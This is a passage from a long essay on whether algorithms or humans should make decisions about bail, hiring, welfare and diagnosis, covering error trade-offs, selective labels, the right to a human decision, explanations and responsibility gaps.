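The answer also depends on how common the illness is. If only 10 people in 1,000 were ill, A would miss one person and raise 99 false alarms, while B would miss two and raise about 50. A would then do less harm only if a miss was more than 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic could therefore be right to use A for patients with symptoms and B for screening healthy people, even if each decider's error rates and the clinic's view of how bad each mistake is were the same for both groups.

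The accuracy argument therefore needs revising. People need a justification for choosing the decider that does more harm, and they can't tell which one that is from accuracy alone. They also have to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and Moor thinks people should keep that kind of value choice for themselves.

This problem affects even the earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois, and compared the judgments of three prison psychiatrists with a simple count of 21 favourable and unfavourable factors. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. Grove and Meehl conclude that the count was superior. That is surely right if a parole board mainly wants to avoid releasing people who will reoffend, but less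 obvious if it mainly wants to avoid keeping people in prison unnecessarily.

Critics put a version of this objection to Dawes in 1978, saying that misclassifying patients and turning away good students must surely do different amounts of harm. The first of Dawes's two replies was that a graduate school has a fixed number of places and needs the best applicants who will fill them, so all that matters is how well a method ranks people. This is correct for a school that admits exactly 20 people. Every weak applicant it admits takes the place of a strong one, so a method that makes fewer mistakes of one kind also makes fewer of the other, whichever kind is worse. The relative harm of the two mistakes still matters in diagnosis, where a clinic can flag as many people as it likes, and in decisions about bail or disability benefit, unless somebody has set a quota.

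His other reply was that the critics had not specified how bad each kind of error would have to be for the clinicians to do better. Not knowing this is no evidence for either side. The clinic can also make some comparisons without knowing it. A formula usually produces a score, and the clinic can move the cut-off. If B is a formula, the clinic could lower its cut-off until it catches 90 ill people, as A does, and then count the false alarms. If there are 70, B is better than A however bad a miss is. If there are 110, A is better at that level of sensitivity, and the clinic still has to weigh misses against false alarms.

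### Outcomes that nobody sees

Such comparisons require knowing who was really ill, but employers and courts don't know how the people they reject or detain would have turned out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because only the selected cases have a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

An algorithm's designers can't solve the problem by assuming that unselected people resemble selected people with similar files. A judge may have jailed one of two defendants with identical records because that defendant threatened a witness in the courtroom. If the algorithm would have released him, its designers might count that as a success because the other defendant behaved well after his release. Admissions and hiring have the same difficulty, and Dawes adds that success can be self-fulfilling. An admissions officer may feel vindicated when a chosen student does well, though the teaching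 may be largely responsible.

Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to make this prediction. Judges release different shares of defendants, and one who releases nearly everyone will see more people fail to return to court than a strict judge will, however skilfully each chooses. A fair comparison between the algorithm and a judge therefore has to use the same release rate for both.

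Their solution uses differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, so that two judges see similar defendants. In this invented example, the lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss it. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. If six of those ten were among the 18, the remaining 80 would include 12 who missed their court date, compared with the strict judge's 15. The outcomes for all 80 are known because the lenient judge released them.

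This shows only whether the algorithm is better at choosing whom else to jail. To find out what would happen if it also released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime (here, mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. These figures rest on more assumptions than the comparison between judges does, and they describe what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions rather than advised judges.

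The researchers also considered whether the judges were pursuing a different goal. A judge who cares particularly about violent crime or racial inequity would look inaccurate when measured by missed court dates. The simulated gains extended to every category of crime, including violent crime, and the researchers found that the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These findings rule out some of the more obvious alternative goals, but not every goal a judge might reasonably have.

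### An experiment with AI interviewers

Another way round the selective labels problem is to randomise. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, across 48 postings (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Because assignment was random, the researchers could compare all the applicants in each group, including those who never got a job.

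Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes a paper's abstract, which reports that AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12 per cent, the number of people who started work by 18 per cent, and the number still there after 30 days by 17 per cent. Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse. About the same proportion of starters stayed for a month after AI and human interviews, so the AI interviews seem to have found more applicants who were good enough, rather than applicants who would stay longer. These figures cover only the first month and don't measure how well people did the job.

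Applicants in both groups accepted offers at similar rates and rated their interviews similarly. But eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, that applicants found the voice agent significantly less natural, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews. Even so, nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI.

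Human recruiters made every hiring decision in the experiment, after evaluating the interviews and the results of a standardised test, so the result does not show that algorithms make better decisions. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* accordingly describes AI agents as "information-collection technologies". The result does complicate the case for Dawes's division of labour, in which people gather the information and a formula combines it, because recruiters did better when software gathered the information and people combined it than when people did both. The experiment does not show whether a formula would have made still better use of the interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, note that many employers already use AI to assess applicants' interview answers. For those employers, the relevant comparison is between the AI's assessments and a recruiter's.

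### Should anyone decide by prediction?

Some critics reject the whole practice of predicting how individuals will turn out and treating them accordingly, which they call predictive optimization. They object, among other things, that algorithms predict what institutions record, which is often a poor substitute for what the institutions care about. For example, courts record arrests rather than crimes, and employers record managers' ratings rather than good work. Dawes admitted that the outcomes in his studies, such as grades, were short-term and "unprofound", but argued that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason to think human judgment would predict them better than a formula.

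That is a fair reply if the expert and the formula are trying to predict the same thing, but not if the record used to judge them is biased. A formula that has learned managers' bias against staff who leave at five will predict the managers' ratings very well. A recruiter who doesn't share the bias will predict them less well, so measured accuracy will favour the formula even though the recruiter is the better decider.

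A related objection is that an algorithm goes out of date as the world changes. Grove and Meehl see a double standard here, because an expert's habits also come from the past. Kuncel and colleagues add that a simple formula keeps most of its predictive power unless a factor that used to predict success starts to predict failure, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. This is more reassuring about a formula with five familiar factors than about a model that draws on thousands of details in a CV, some of which may have predicted success only at one firm in one year.

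Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a decision concerns one person. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. The odds clearly matter, even though the prisoner will pull the trigger only once. The example shows that accuracy matters to individuals, but not that the decider with the best average offers everybody the best odds. Suppose software misses 20 per cent of tumours in women with dense breast tissue and 5 per cent in other women, while radiologists miss 10 per cent in both groups. If one cancer patient in ten has dense tissue, the software misses 6.5 per cent overall and is better on average, but a woman who knows she has dense tissue would be right to prefer the radiologist. Grove and Meehl recognise the underlying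 difficulty, which is that the same person belongs to many groups with different odds. A clinic could avoid it in this example by using radiologists for women with dense tissue and software for the rest.

The critics also argue that knowing what will happen to someone is different from knowing what would help. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing any intervention involves a prediction, because people choose it expecting it to improve the outcome. They are right, but it is a different prediction. A bail algorithm estimates who will miss a court date if released, not who would turn up if the court sent a text message the day before. For some defendants, the effect of the message may be more useful to know.

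Defenders of algorithms reply to all these objections that human judgment has the same faults. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, describes a criminal justice system that is inconsistent, mistaken in its predictions and unequal in its effects. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. Judges also make predictions from equally imperfect records, and do so less consistently. Anyone who objects to the algorithm because it is wrong about many people should object at least as strongly to a judge who is wrong about more people.

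This reply succeeds if the court has to choose between the judge and the algorithm. But sometimes the court can do without a prediction, for example by releasing everyone charged with minor offences and sending them all reminders of their court dates. Similarly, an employer could set a minimum standard and draw lots among the applicants who meet it. If the best available prediction accounts for a fifth of the variation in job performance, the employer may lose fairly little by drawing lots among people whose scores are close. A court that jails people on a prediction of similar strength imposes a far heavier burden on those it is wrong about, and it would have to justify that burden even if it used the most accurate predictor.

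## Do people have a right to a human decision?

A right to a human decision is a person's claim to have a human make certain decisions about them, or be able to redo those decisions. A person might have this right even if an algorithm would decide more accurately. It has to be more than a preference, because honoring it may harm other people. If a benefits office keeps officials who make more mistakes than its software would, some claimants will go without money they are owed.

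Many governments endorse a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the right's supporters. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), the legal scholar Yuval Shany traces the idea to a 1978 French law. Lawmakers' support doesn't show that the right is justified. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), Shany says that he mostly describes how people have justified the right, and doesn't propose a new justification.

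### Three forms of the right

The ICML paper distinguishes three forms of this right. A right to *contest* lets a person take an algorithm's decision to a human reviewer. Britain moved towards this form in February 2026, when it largely dropped its general ban on automated decisions but kept people's right to challenge them (Burges Salmon, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025*). A right to *opt out* lets a person ask for a human before the algorithm decides. A right to *exclude* keeps algorithms out of a whole class of decisions. For example, an EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account (quoted in Jeremias Adams-Prassl, *Should we ban automated decisions?*, 2025). Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets individuals opt out of certain automated decisions or bans those decisions.

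People contest a decision after they know the result, so hardly anyone will ask a human to check one that went in their favour. People who opt out must do so before they know the result, and may pick whichever decider they expect to be lenient. In selection, this can hurt others, because a weak applicant who is accepted by a lenient recruiter takes someone else's place. Excluding algorithms removes the choice, even for people who would rather deal with a machine, as most applicants in the Philippine interview experiment did when they could choose.

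All three forms depend on distinguishing human decisions from machine ones, and the ICML paper warns that hybrid deciders will blur the distinction. Every algorithmic decision also contains earlier human ones, such as the choice of target and cut-off. The Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, infers that the dispute is about timing, and that people who demand a human decision want a human to look at their case after the algorithm has processed it.

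Huq examines the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects them all. He focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail, and leaves out most questions that courts settle by trial.

### Would a human make fewer mistakes?

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and the authorities denied her federal housing assistance. Nobody discovered the error until "one conscientious human being" looked into it. If humans catch mistakes like this, people who stand to lose their homes seem entitled to a human decision.

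Huq replies that American courts require only a procedure that keeps the overall error rate acceptably low, not a correct decision for everyone. He thinks algorithms will often make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases by the criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues, which found that relying on an algorithm could have cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent.

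Accuracy therefore can't justify a general right to a human decision, because the machine will sometimes be more accurate. It can still support a narrower claim for people in groups for which the software works badly, such as the women with dense breast tissue in the earlier example. Huq accepts that errors concentrated on a disadvantaged race or gender raise serious concerns, but he treats them as a problem of equality, which returning to more error-prone humans would not solve.

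### A day in court

Some people want to take part in a decision even if they can't change it. Huq quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who thinks people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth". Another scholar, T. R. S. Allan, connects the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance with their participation as responsible equals.

Huq doesn't find this interest in American criminal law. Defendants mostly speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves have to follow formal rules. He concludes that the law protects their choice of representative, not personal involvement for its own sake. He also points out that facing a human can be humiliating. An official working through a pile of claims may rank people in minutes, discuss their failings in front of strangers, or dislike them. Huq suspects that the demand for a human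 is "little more than an aesthetic preference" that our children may not share.

The argument about lawyers is weak, because a defendant does take part when her lawyer puts her side to somebody who has to consider it. The point about humiliation is better, but it only counts against forcing people to see a human. Claimants who dread the interview could choose the software without taking the interview away from those who want to be heard.

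Defenders of the right still have to explain why participation requires a human listener. A claimant who types her account into a box hasn't participated if nothing ever processes it. She has some influence if a language model processes it and may change the outcome as a result, but a hearing may require somebody who understands what it is like to need the money. Huq doesn't settle whether it does, and admits he may have no complete answer to Allan.

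### Facts that only the applicant knows

Participation has a more practical value when the applicant knows something the decider doesn't. The records about Taylor were wrong, and she was well placed to say so. Huq raises four objections to basing a right to human review on cases like hers.

Huq argues that human reviewers make new mistakes. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites research in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the results less accurate.

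Huq also expects people with bad cases to appeal. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and doubts that a reviewer can easily tell them from the Catherines. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claimants and is wrong about 100 of them. Sixty of those 100 appeal, as do 180 of the 900 it refused correctly. If the reviewer grants 80 per cent of the good appeals and 20 per cent of the bad ones, 48 people gain benefits they were due and 36 gain benefits they were not due. If the reviewer instead grants 30 per cent of the bad appeals, 54 people gain benefits they were not due, and the appeals cause more mistakes than they correct. Appeals might still be worth having if wrongly refusing someone is worse than wrongly paying someone. But Huq notes that money paid to an undeserving claimant may be money that a needy one doesn't get. He also expects wealth, education and class to affect who appeals.

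He also objects that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so an applicant's unexpected facts would make no difference. Finally, he argues that if the software does lack relevant information, the government should improve the data for everyone instead of helping people one at a time.

Neither fits Taylor's case. She wanted the authorities to stop relying on false information, rather than to consider an unusual fact, and a fixed list of relevant facts doesn't protect against wrong entries. Improving the data for future decisions wouldn't get her housing now. Huq answers that a mistake doesn't by itself wrong anyone, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But they accept this because they can't tell which convicts are innocent. It would be outrageous to keep a man in prison once everyone knew that somebody else had committed the crime.

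Reviewers can add mistakes, but the risk depends on what they may reconsider. A false record, like the hip cast in Meehl's example, is easy to check and obviously relevant. A reviewer who may correct only facts of this kind has far less room for error than a judge who may rethink a whole sentence. So people have a claim to get false information about themselves corrected before it does them serious harm. They need a human for this whenever the software can't assess the evidence they bring.

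### Being treated as an individual

People also object to how an algorithm decides. Some argue that a government should not use force against people, or deny them a benefit, without good reasons. Huq answers that officials often give no reasons, as when police stop people in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that there are reasons behind an algorithm's decisions, which its designers supplied when they chose its data and target.

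Officials may owe people reasons even though they often fail to give them. Huq's point about designers is stronger, but it covers only part of what a person might ask. The designers of a housing check can explain why it uses unpaid rent, but they may be unable to explain why it put Taylor below the cutoff and her neighbour above it.

Critics also object that algorithms judge people by what others like them have done. Defenders of individual justice want the decider to assess each case on its own merits and to notice relevant facts that the rule-makers didn't foresee. Huq replies that humans generalise too, and that designers can give an algorithm all the individual evidence that is reasonably available. A language model that reads a claimant's whole letter will have more of that evidence than an official who reads only the form.

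Huq distinguishes predictions from findings about the past, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine tenths of the time, so its owner, who is out, can infer that it is probably blue now. A friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's is acceptable for predictions. But penalties based on it are bad at deterring people, because they don't depend on what those people did. He rejects this as a ground for a right to a human decision because the government, not the individual, has the interest in deterrence.

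Suppose 90 out of every 100 claimants with a certain pattern in their bank records have lied about their income, and a benefits office fines all 100. The ten honest claimants have a grievance of their own, separate from any concern of the government's, because the office would have fined them whether they lied or not. But an official who fined all 100 by hand would wrong the honest ten in the same way. The example supports a right to individual evidence before punishment, which people could hold against humans and machines alike.

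### Power and the growth of the law

Human decisions may also have benefits beyond the individual case. Because they are slow and expensive, they limit how much power a government can use. For instance, an army might use drones far more often if they could kill without a human decision. Judges who apply vague standards also update the law when they decide cases, whereas designers have to specify a model's goal in full. Algorithms also tend to strengthen organisations that already have more data and computing power than the people they deal with.

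Huq takes these concerns seriously but doubts that an individual right would help. People give away their privacy for small rewards even when the law lets them refuse, and he sees no reason to expect scattered individuals to curb a powerful institution by asking for human decisions. He would rather audit the software or break up concentrations of power. He is right that these concerns don't give Taylor a claim to a human decision. But they might justify excluding machines from certain decisions, such as killing, because a ban works whether or not individuals invoke it.

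### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". If software is flawed, he argues, the government owes people better software rather than an unreliable human. An algorithm is well calibrated in his sense if it doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance. He wants the right to cover due process, privacy and equality as well.

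In statistics, calibration has the narrower meaning that predicted chances match how often things happen. Suppose software estimates how likely each of 1,000 defendants is to miss a court date, and the court releases them all.

| Predicted chance of missing court | Defendants | Number who missed it | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

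This software is perfectly calibrated overall, but its scores may still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose that, of the 300 people in the middle row, 200 live in the city and 100 in the country, and that 40 of the city residents and 50 of the country residents missed court. The true rates are 20 per cent and 50 per cent, so the software overstates the risk for city residents and understates it for country residents. A city resident jailed because of a 30 per cent score could fairly say that the software was badly calibrated for people like him.

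Calibration isn't enough, either. Of the 1,000 defendants, 260 missed court, so software that gave everyone a 26 per cent chance of doing so would also be calibrated, but useless. Software can also be calibrated for two groups and still lead a court to treat the people who would have turned up very differently. Suppose there are two groups of 500 defendants, and the software correctly gives each person either a 10 or a 60 per cent chance of missing court. The higher score goes to 100 people in the first group and 300 in the second. If the court jails everyone with that score, it jails 40 of the 400 people in the first group who would have turned up, or 10 per cent. In the second group it jails 120 of 300, or 40 per cent. Huq recognises this problem, and notes that equalising one measure of false positives makes another unequal.

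The right he proposes would improve on a right to a human decision in some ways, since fixing the software helps people who would never appeal. But calibration is a property of a whole system, so Taylor could not have discovered from her own case whether the software was well calibrated. Even an auditor would struggle to check the scores of people whom the court jailed, because of the selective labels problem. And perfect calibration would not have corrected her record. She needed a right to contest the decision as well as a right to good software.

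Huq also would not let machines decide where nobody has a sound measure of what they are supposed to predict, as critics say of software that evaluates teachers, or where the decision has an ethical element. The second exception may cover many more decisions than he supposes if, as Johnson argued against Moor, ordinary software involves value choices. Huq can answer this objection only if people make those choices before the software runs.

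Others consider the opposite right, to a decision by a machine. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese expects that people may one day demand machine decisions because they are better. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, already argues for a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, where it outperforms humans. Such a right is most attractive in medicine. A patient whose hospital refuses to use a more accurate test has a serious complaint, and it would be odd to respond by citing her right to a human decision.

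### Is it demeaning to be judged by a machine?

Shany thinks the deeper reason for the right is dignity. In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, he argues that the power to decide someone's fate implies a higher rank, so automated decisions may suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. He adds that a machine has no empathy or solidarity, and deals with a "data shadow" instead of a whole person.

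Huq distrusts appeals to dignity. He cites a 2011 survey that found Supreme Court justices using the word in five different senses. He also thinks machines can sometimes protect dignity. Users of Woebot, a therapy program, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and people who claim welfare might prefer software to an official for the same reason.

Shany's argument about rank doesn't work well as it stands. Traffic lights control when drivers stop, but nobody thinks they outrank drivers. Likewise, an employer who chooses between two applicants by tossing a coin doesn't make either of them inferior to the coin. The employer has power over the applicants and has chosen how to use it. The complaint is stronger if it is about what that choice expresses. A firm that interviews applicants for management jobs in person but lets software reject applicants for cleaning jobs seems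 to regard the second group as not worth anyone's time. A hospital that uses software to give every patient the most accurate reading it can doesn't express that attitude. The insult comes from the institution's contempt, which it can also show by assigning a careless official.

People disagree about whether it is more demeaning to be judged by a human or an algorithm, so dignity supports a right to opt out of algorithmic decisions better than it supports a ban on them. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), Shany concedes that many people may prefer AI. He would let humans and software decide together, provided that humans can meaningfully reconsider the result. Under his proposal, the right to a human decision would cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not what appears in a social media feed.

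### Refusing an AI diagnosis

Shany would extend the right to encounters that are not decisions, including those between doctors and patients. He thinks some patients may legitimately expect a human doctor to diagnose them. This claim has an advantage over a job applicant's, because patients may already refuse treatment for reasons their doctors think foolish. If a woman may decline a mammogram, it seems strange that she can't have one and refuse to let software read it. She bears most of the risk if the radiologist is less accurate than the software, whereas an applicant who opts out may take a job from somebody else.

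But a right to refuse one thing isn't automatically a right to receive another. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, a patient who refuses the software is asking for a radiologist's time. Suppose a screening programme lets software clear 9,000 of its 10,000 mammograms, and 3 per cent of those 9,000 women opt out. Radiologists would have to read 270 more images. Most programmes could probably manage that, but if half the women opted out, the extra 4,500 images might delay treatment for women with cancer. The right therefore depends on how it affects other patients. The case for it is also weaker if the disease is infectious, or if parents are refusing a better test on behalf of a child.

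Patients can use a right to a human decision only if somebody tells them that software is involved and how its accuracy compares with a doctor's. They can ask for a doctor to look at the scan and form an opinion, but they can't sensibly demand that no software process the image, because scanners themselves contain software.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on grounds other than accuracy, because they expect arguments from accuracy to weaken as machines improve. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment. Jurors who convict a defendant know that they could one day be defendants themselves. Judgment is then something equals do to each other as part of governing themselves. A machine can't judge on these terms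 because it can't stand trial, so they write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

The argument works well for juries but poorly for some other decision-makers. A male doctor will never have ovarian cancer, but his patients don't think this disqualifies him from diagnosing it. Many judges are also very unlikely to face the charges they hear, such as sleeping rough. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that role reversal need only be possible in principle, but then it is less clear that the possibility will make a judge more humble.

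Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves further ends, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to restrain people from imposing harsh rules on others, it might be enough that the legislators who approve sentencing software are subject to it themselves. No other arrangement would work, however, if the purpose is for one citizen to answer to another.

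In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program that reduced the sentences of dying defendants would only be applying a more lenient rule. Huq argues that nobody can have a right to mercy, because mercy is a gift. But a defendant might still be entitled to a judge who is capable of mercy, just as someone who buys a raffle ticket is entitled to be in the draw but not to win. The greater difficulty is that judges may show mercy mainly to people who remind them of themselves, and the growing disparities after 2005 are a warning of this.

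So the argument makes a reasonable case for excluding machines from convicting and sentencing people, where a community condemns one of its own members, but it hardly applies to mammograms or loans. Others reach similar conclusions about courts for different reasons. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley interprets the European right to a fair trial in terms of dignity, understood as protection from dehumanisation. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) describes adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment, and asks whether English law should enforce an AI's ruling even in a construction dispute where both sides had agreed to accept it. Role-reversibility is less persuasive in that case, because two building firms that choose a fast, cheap machine over a slow arbitrator are not asking anyone to condemn them.

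### Does anyone owe an explanation?

Many people who ask for a human decision may really want to know why they were turned down. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of her debts can pay them off and try again or, if she has no debts, prove that the bank is mistaken.

However, medicine relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Patients mostly wanted to know whether it was safe and effective, which could be learned from experience and trials. By the same reasoning, a patient might accept a diagnosis from software whose workings are obscure if good studies show how often it is right.

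This argument is convincing for diagnosis, which has what Moor called clear standards, but much less so for selection. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether the decision was fair has to look at the reasons. Even in diagnosis, though, a patient may want reasons, because a doctor who knows which part of the scan looked suspicious can examine it again.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that the law requires reasons largely to restrain human discretion. An official who has to justify a refusal worries about her reputation, her colleagues' approval and the outcome of any court review. Software has no such worries, so requiring it to produce an explanation will not restrain it in the same way. The explanation could still inform the applicant, provided it is true.

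Shany asks for explanations that are intelligible to laypeople and authentic, meaning that they reflect what the system actually relied on. A points formula can satisfy both conditions. For example, a lender can tell an applicant that they scored 52, needed 60, and lost ten points for a missed payment. With more complex models, an explanation can meet one condition without meeting the other. A complete account of the calculation would be authentic but unreadable. A language model can write a clear and sympathetic paragraph, but it produces that paragraph in the same way as any other text, so the reasons in it may not be the ones that determined the answer. Shany, writing in November 2025, thought that good explanations might be unattainable for some systems, which would leave institutions to choose between using those systems without explanations and not using them.

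An employer can partly test a model's explanations by changing the applications. Suppose a model rejects a CV and the stated reason is a two-year gap in employment. The employer fills the gap and resubmits the CV. If the model still rejects it, the gap was not decisive. If the employer then changes only the name of the applicant's university, which was not in the explanation, and the model accepts the CV, the explanation left out something important. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so the employer would need to repeat the test on many CVs. Applicants can't do this themselves, which is a reason to put the duty on the employer.

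In selection, institutions owe people an explanation accurate enough to act on, and software that can't give one is unsuitable however well it predicts. Having a human decide instead doesn't by itself fulfil this duty, since a recruiter can also reject someone for one reason and write down another.

### Humans before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl, who supports stronger protection for workers, judges the right more harshly than Huq does. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he examines the motives for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". In his 2025 discussion note, he argues that a single rule for fields as different as consumer finance and healthcare will be too general to apply consistently, too detailed to make sense everywhere, or both. He also thinks adding a human can make matters worse.

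He would have the law protect human agency at other points. Humans *before* the loop, the people a system will affect, would have a say in its design. Humans *after* the loop would review individual decisions when someone challenges them. Humans *above* the loop would regularly examine the system as a whole. He would also allow targeted bans, such as a ban on firing workers automatically. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, the EU has adopted several of his team's proposals in its rules for platform work, which cover 43 million people.

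Adams-Prassl rejects only a general right that covers every significant decision and relies on one human at the end of the process. He still accepts narrower rights, since review after the loop is in effect a right to contest, and a ban on automatic dismissal is a right to exclude machines from one kind of decision. The arguments about participation, dignity and mercy support his rejection of a general right, because each is persuasive for some decisions and irrelevant to others.

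His most useful addition is the human before the loop, because none of the individual rights lets people influence what an algorithm is designed to achieve. In the earlier example of software trained on managers' biased ratings, a rejected applicant who appeals to a human may have the appeal decided by one of those managers. If the firm had consulted its staff, they could have pointed out the problem before the software rejected anyone. But consultation works best for people who belong to an organisation and have somebody to speak for them. Job applicants usually don't know one another, and most won't hear of the software until it has turned them down, so they depend much more on being able to contest the result.

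## Who answers for an algorithm's mistakes?

An applicant who successfully contests a rejection gets another chance at the job, but she may also want somebody to admit the mistake, explain how it happened and compensate her. If a recruiter made the mistake, she can ask this of the recruiter and the employer. If software made it, everyone involved may have an excuse. The recruiter never saw her application, the employer relied on a widely used product, and the vendor has never heard of her. A responsibility gap exists when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether algorithms create such gaps or just help people evade responsibility they do have.

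### Machines that nobody controls

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets these conditions. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A product's instructions, whether written or generally understood, describe what it will do and so transfer control from the maker to the user.

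Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when machines learn. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that its designers cannot read, so they can only test how it behaves. If it keeps learning after they sell it, their tests go out of date. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

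The user has no more control over the lift than the manufacturer does, and it makes no sense to blame the lift itself, so nobody is responsible. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control, and unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines.

He doesn't think every accident needs a culprit. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. He worries that such cases will become common in areas of life where somebody used to answer for mistakes.

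One of Matthias's examples is software that researchers built to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. They made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best he could and can't justly be blamed. Nor can a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the software is meant for places without one.

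This example doesn't fit the argument very well, because the programmers had control over the false alarms. They chose to have more of them because they thought missed cancers were worse, and if they are blameless, it is because that was a good choice.

### Is it enough to know the error rate?

Several philosophers, including Daniel Tigard and Johannes Himmelreich, deny that these machines have to leave a gap in responsibility. One argument for this view is that the people who deploy a system can know roughly how often it will be wrong. A clinic that uses cancer software with a specificity of 90 per cent on 1,000 healthy people should expect about 100 false alarms, though it can't tell which patients will get them. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors.

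But people can be responsible for a harm without knowing whom it will befall. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible, even though he couldn't have known which child it would be. Likewise, if the clinic starts treating all 100 people without doing a second test that it could easily have done, it is to blame for what happens to each of them. If no second test exists and the software saves many more people than it harms, the clinic may have done nothing wrong. If so, nobody deserves blame, just as nobody does when a surgeon takes a justified risk and the patient dies. The patients may still be owed an explanation and compensation.

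The software could also fail in a way that nobody predicted. Suppose the clinic buys a new microscope camera and specificity drops to 60 per cent, so that 400 healthy people get a false alarm. Whether anyone is to blame depends on whether somebody should have checked. If the vendor knew that the software was sensitive to the type of camera and didn't tell the clinic, the vendor is at fault. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for failing to advertise a product's dangers. If the clinic never checked its results after installing the software, it neglected what Kuflik calls background oversight. A responsibility gap remains only if everyone took reasonable care and still did not foresee the failure. This can happen, but much less often than Matthias's argument implies.

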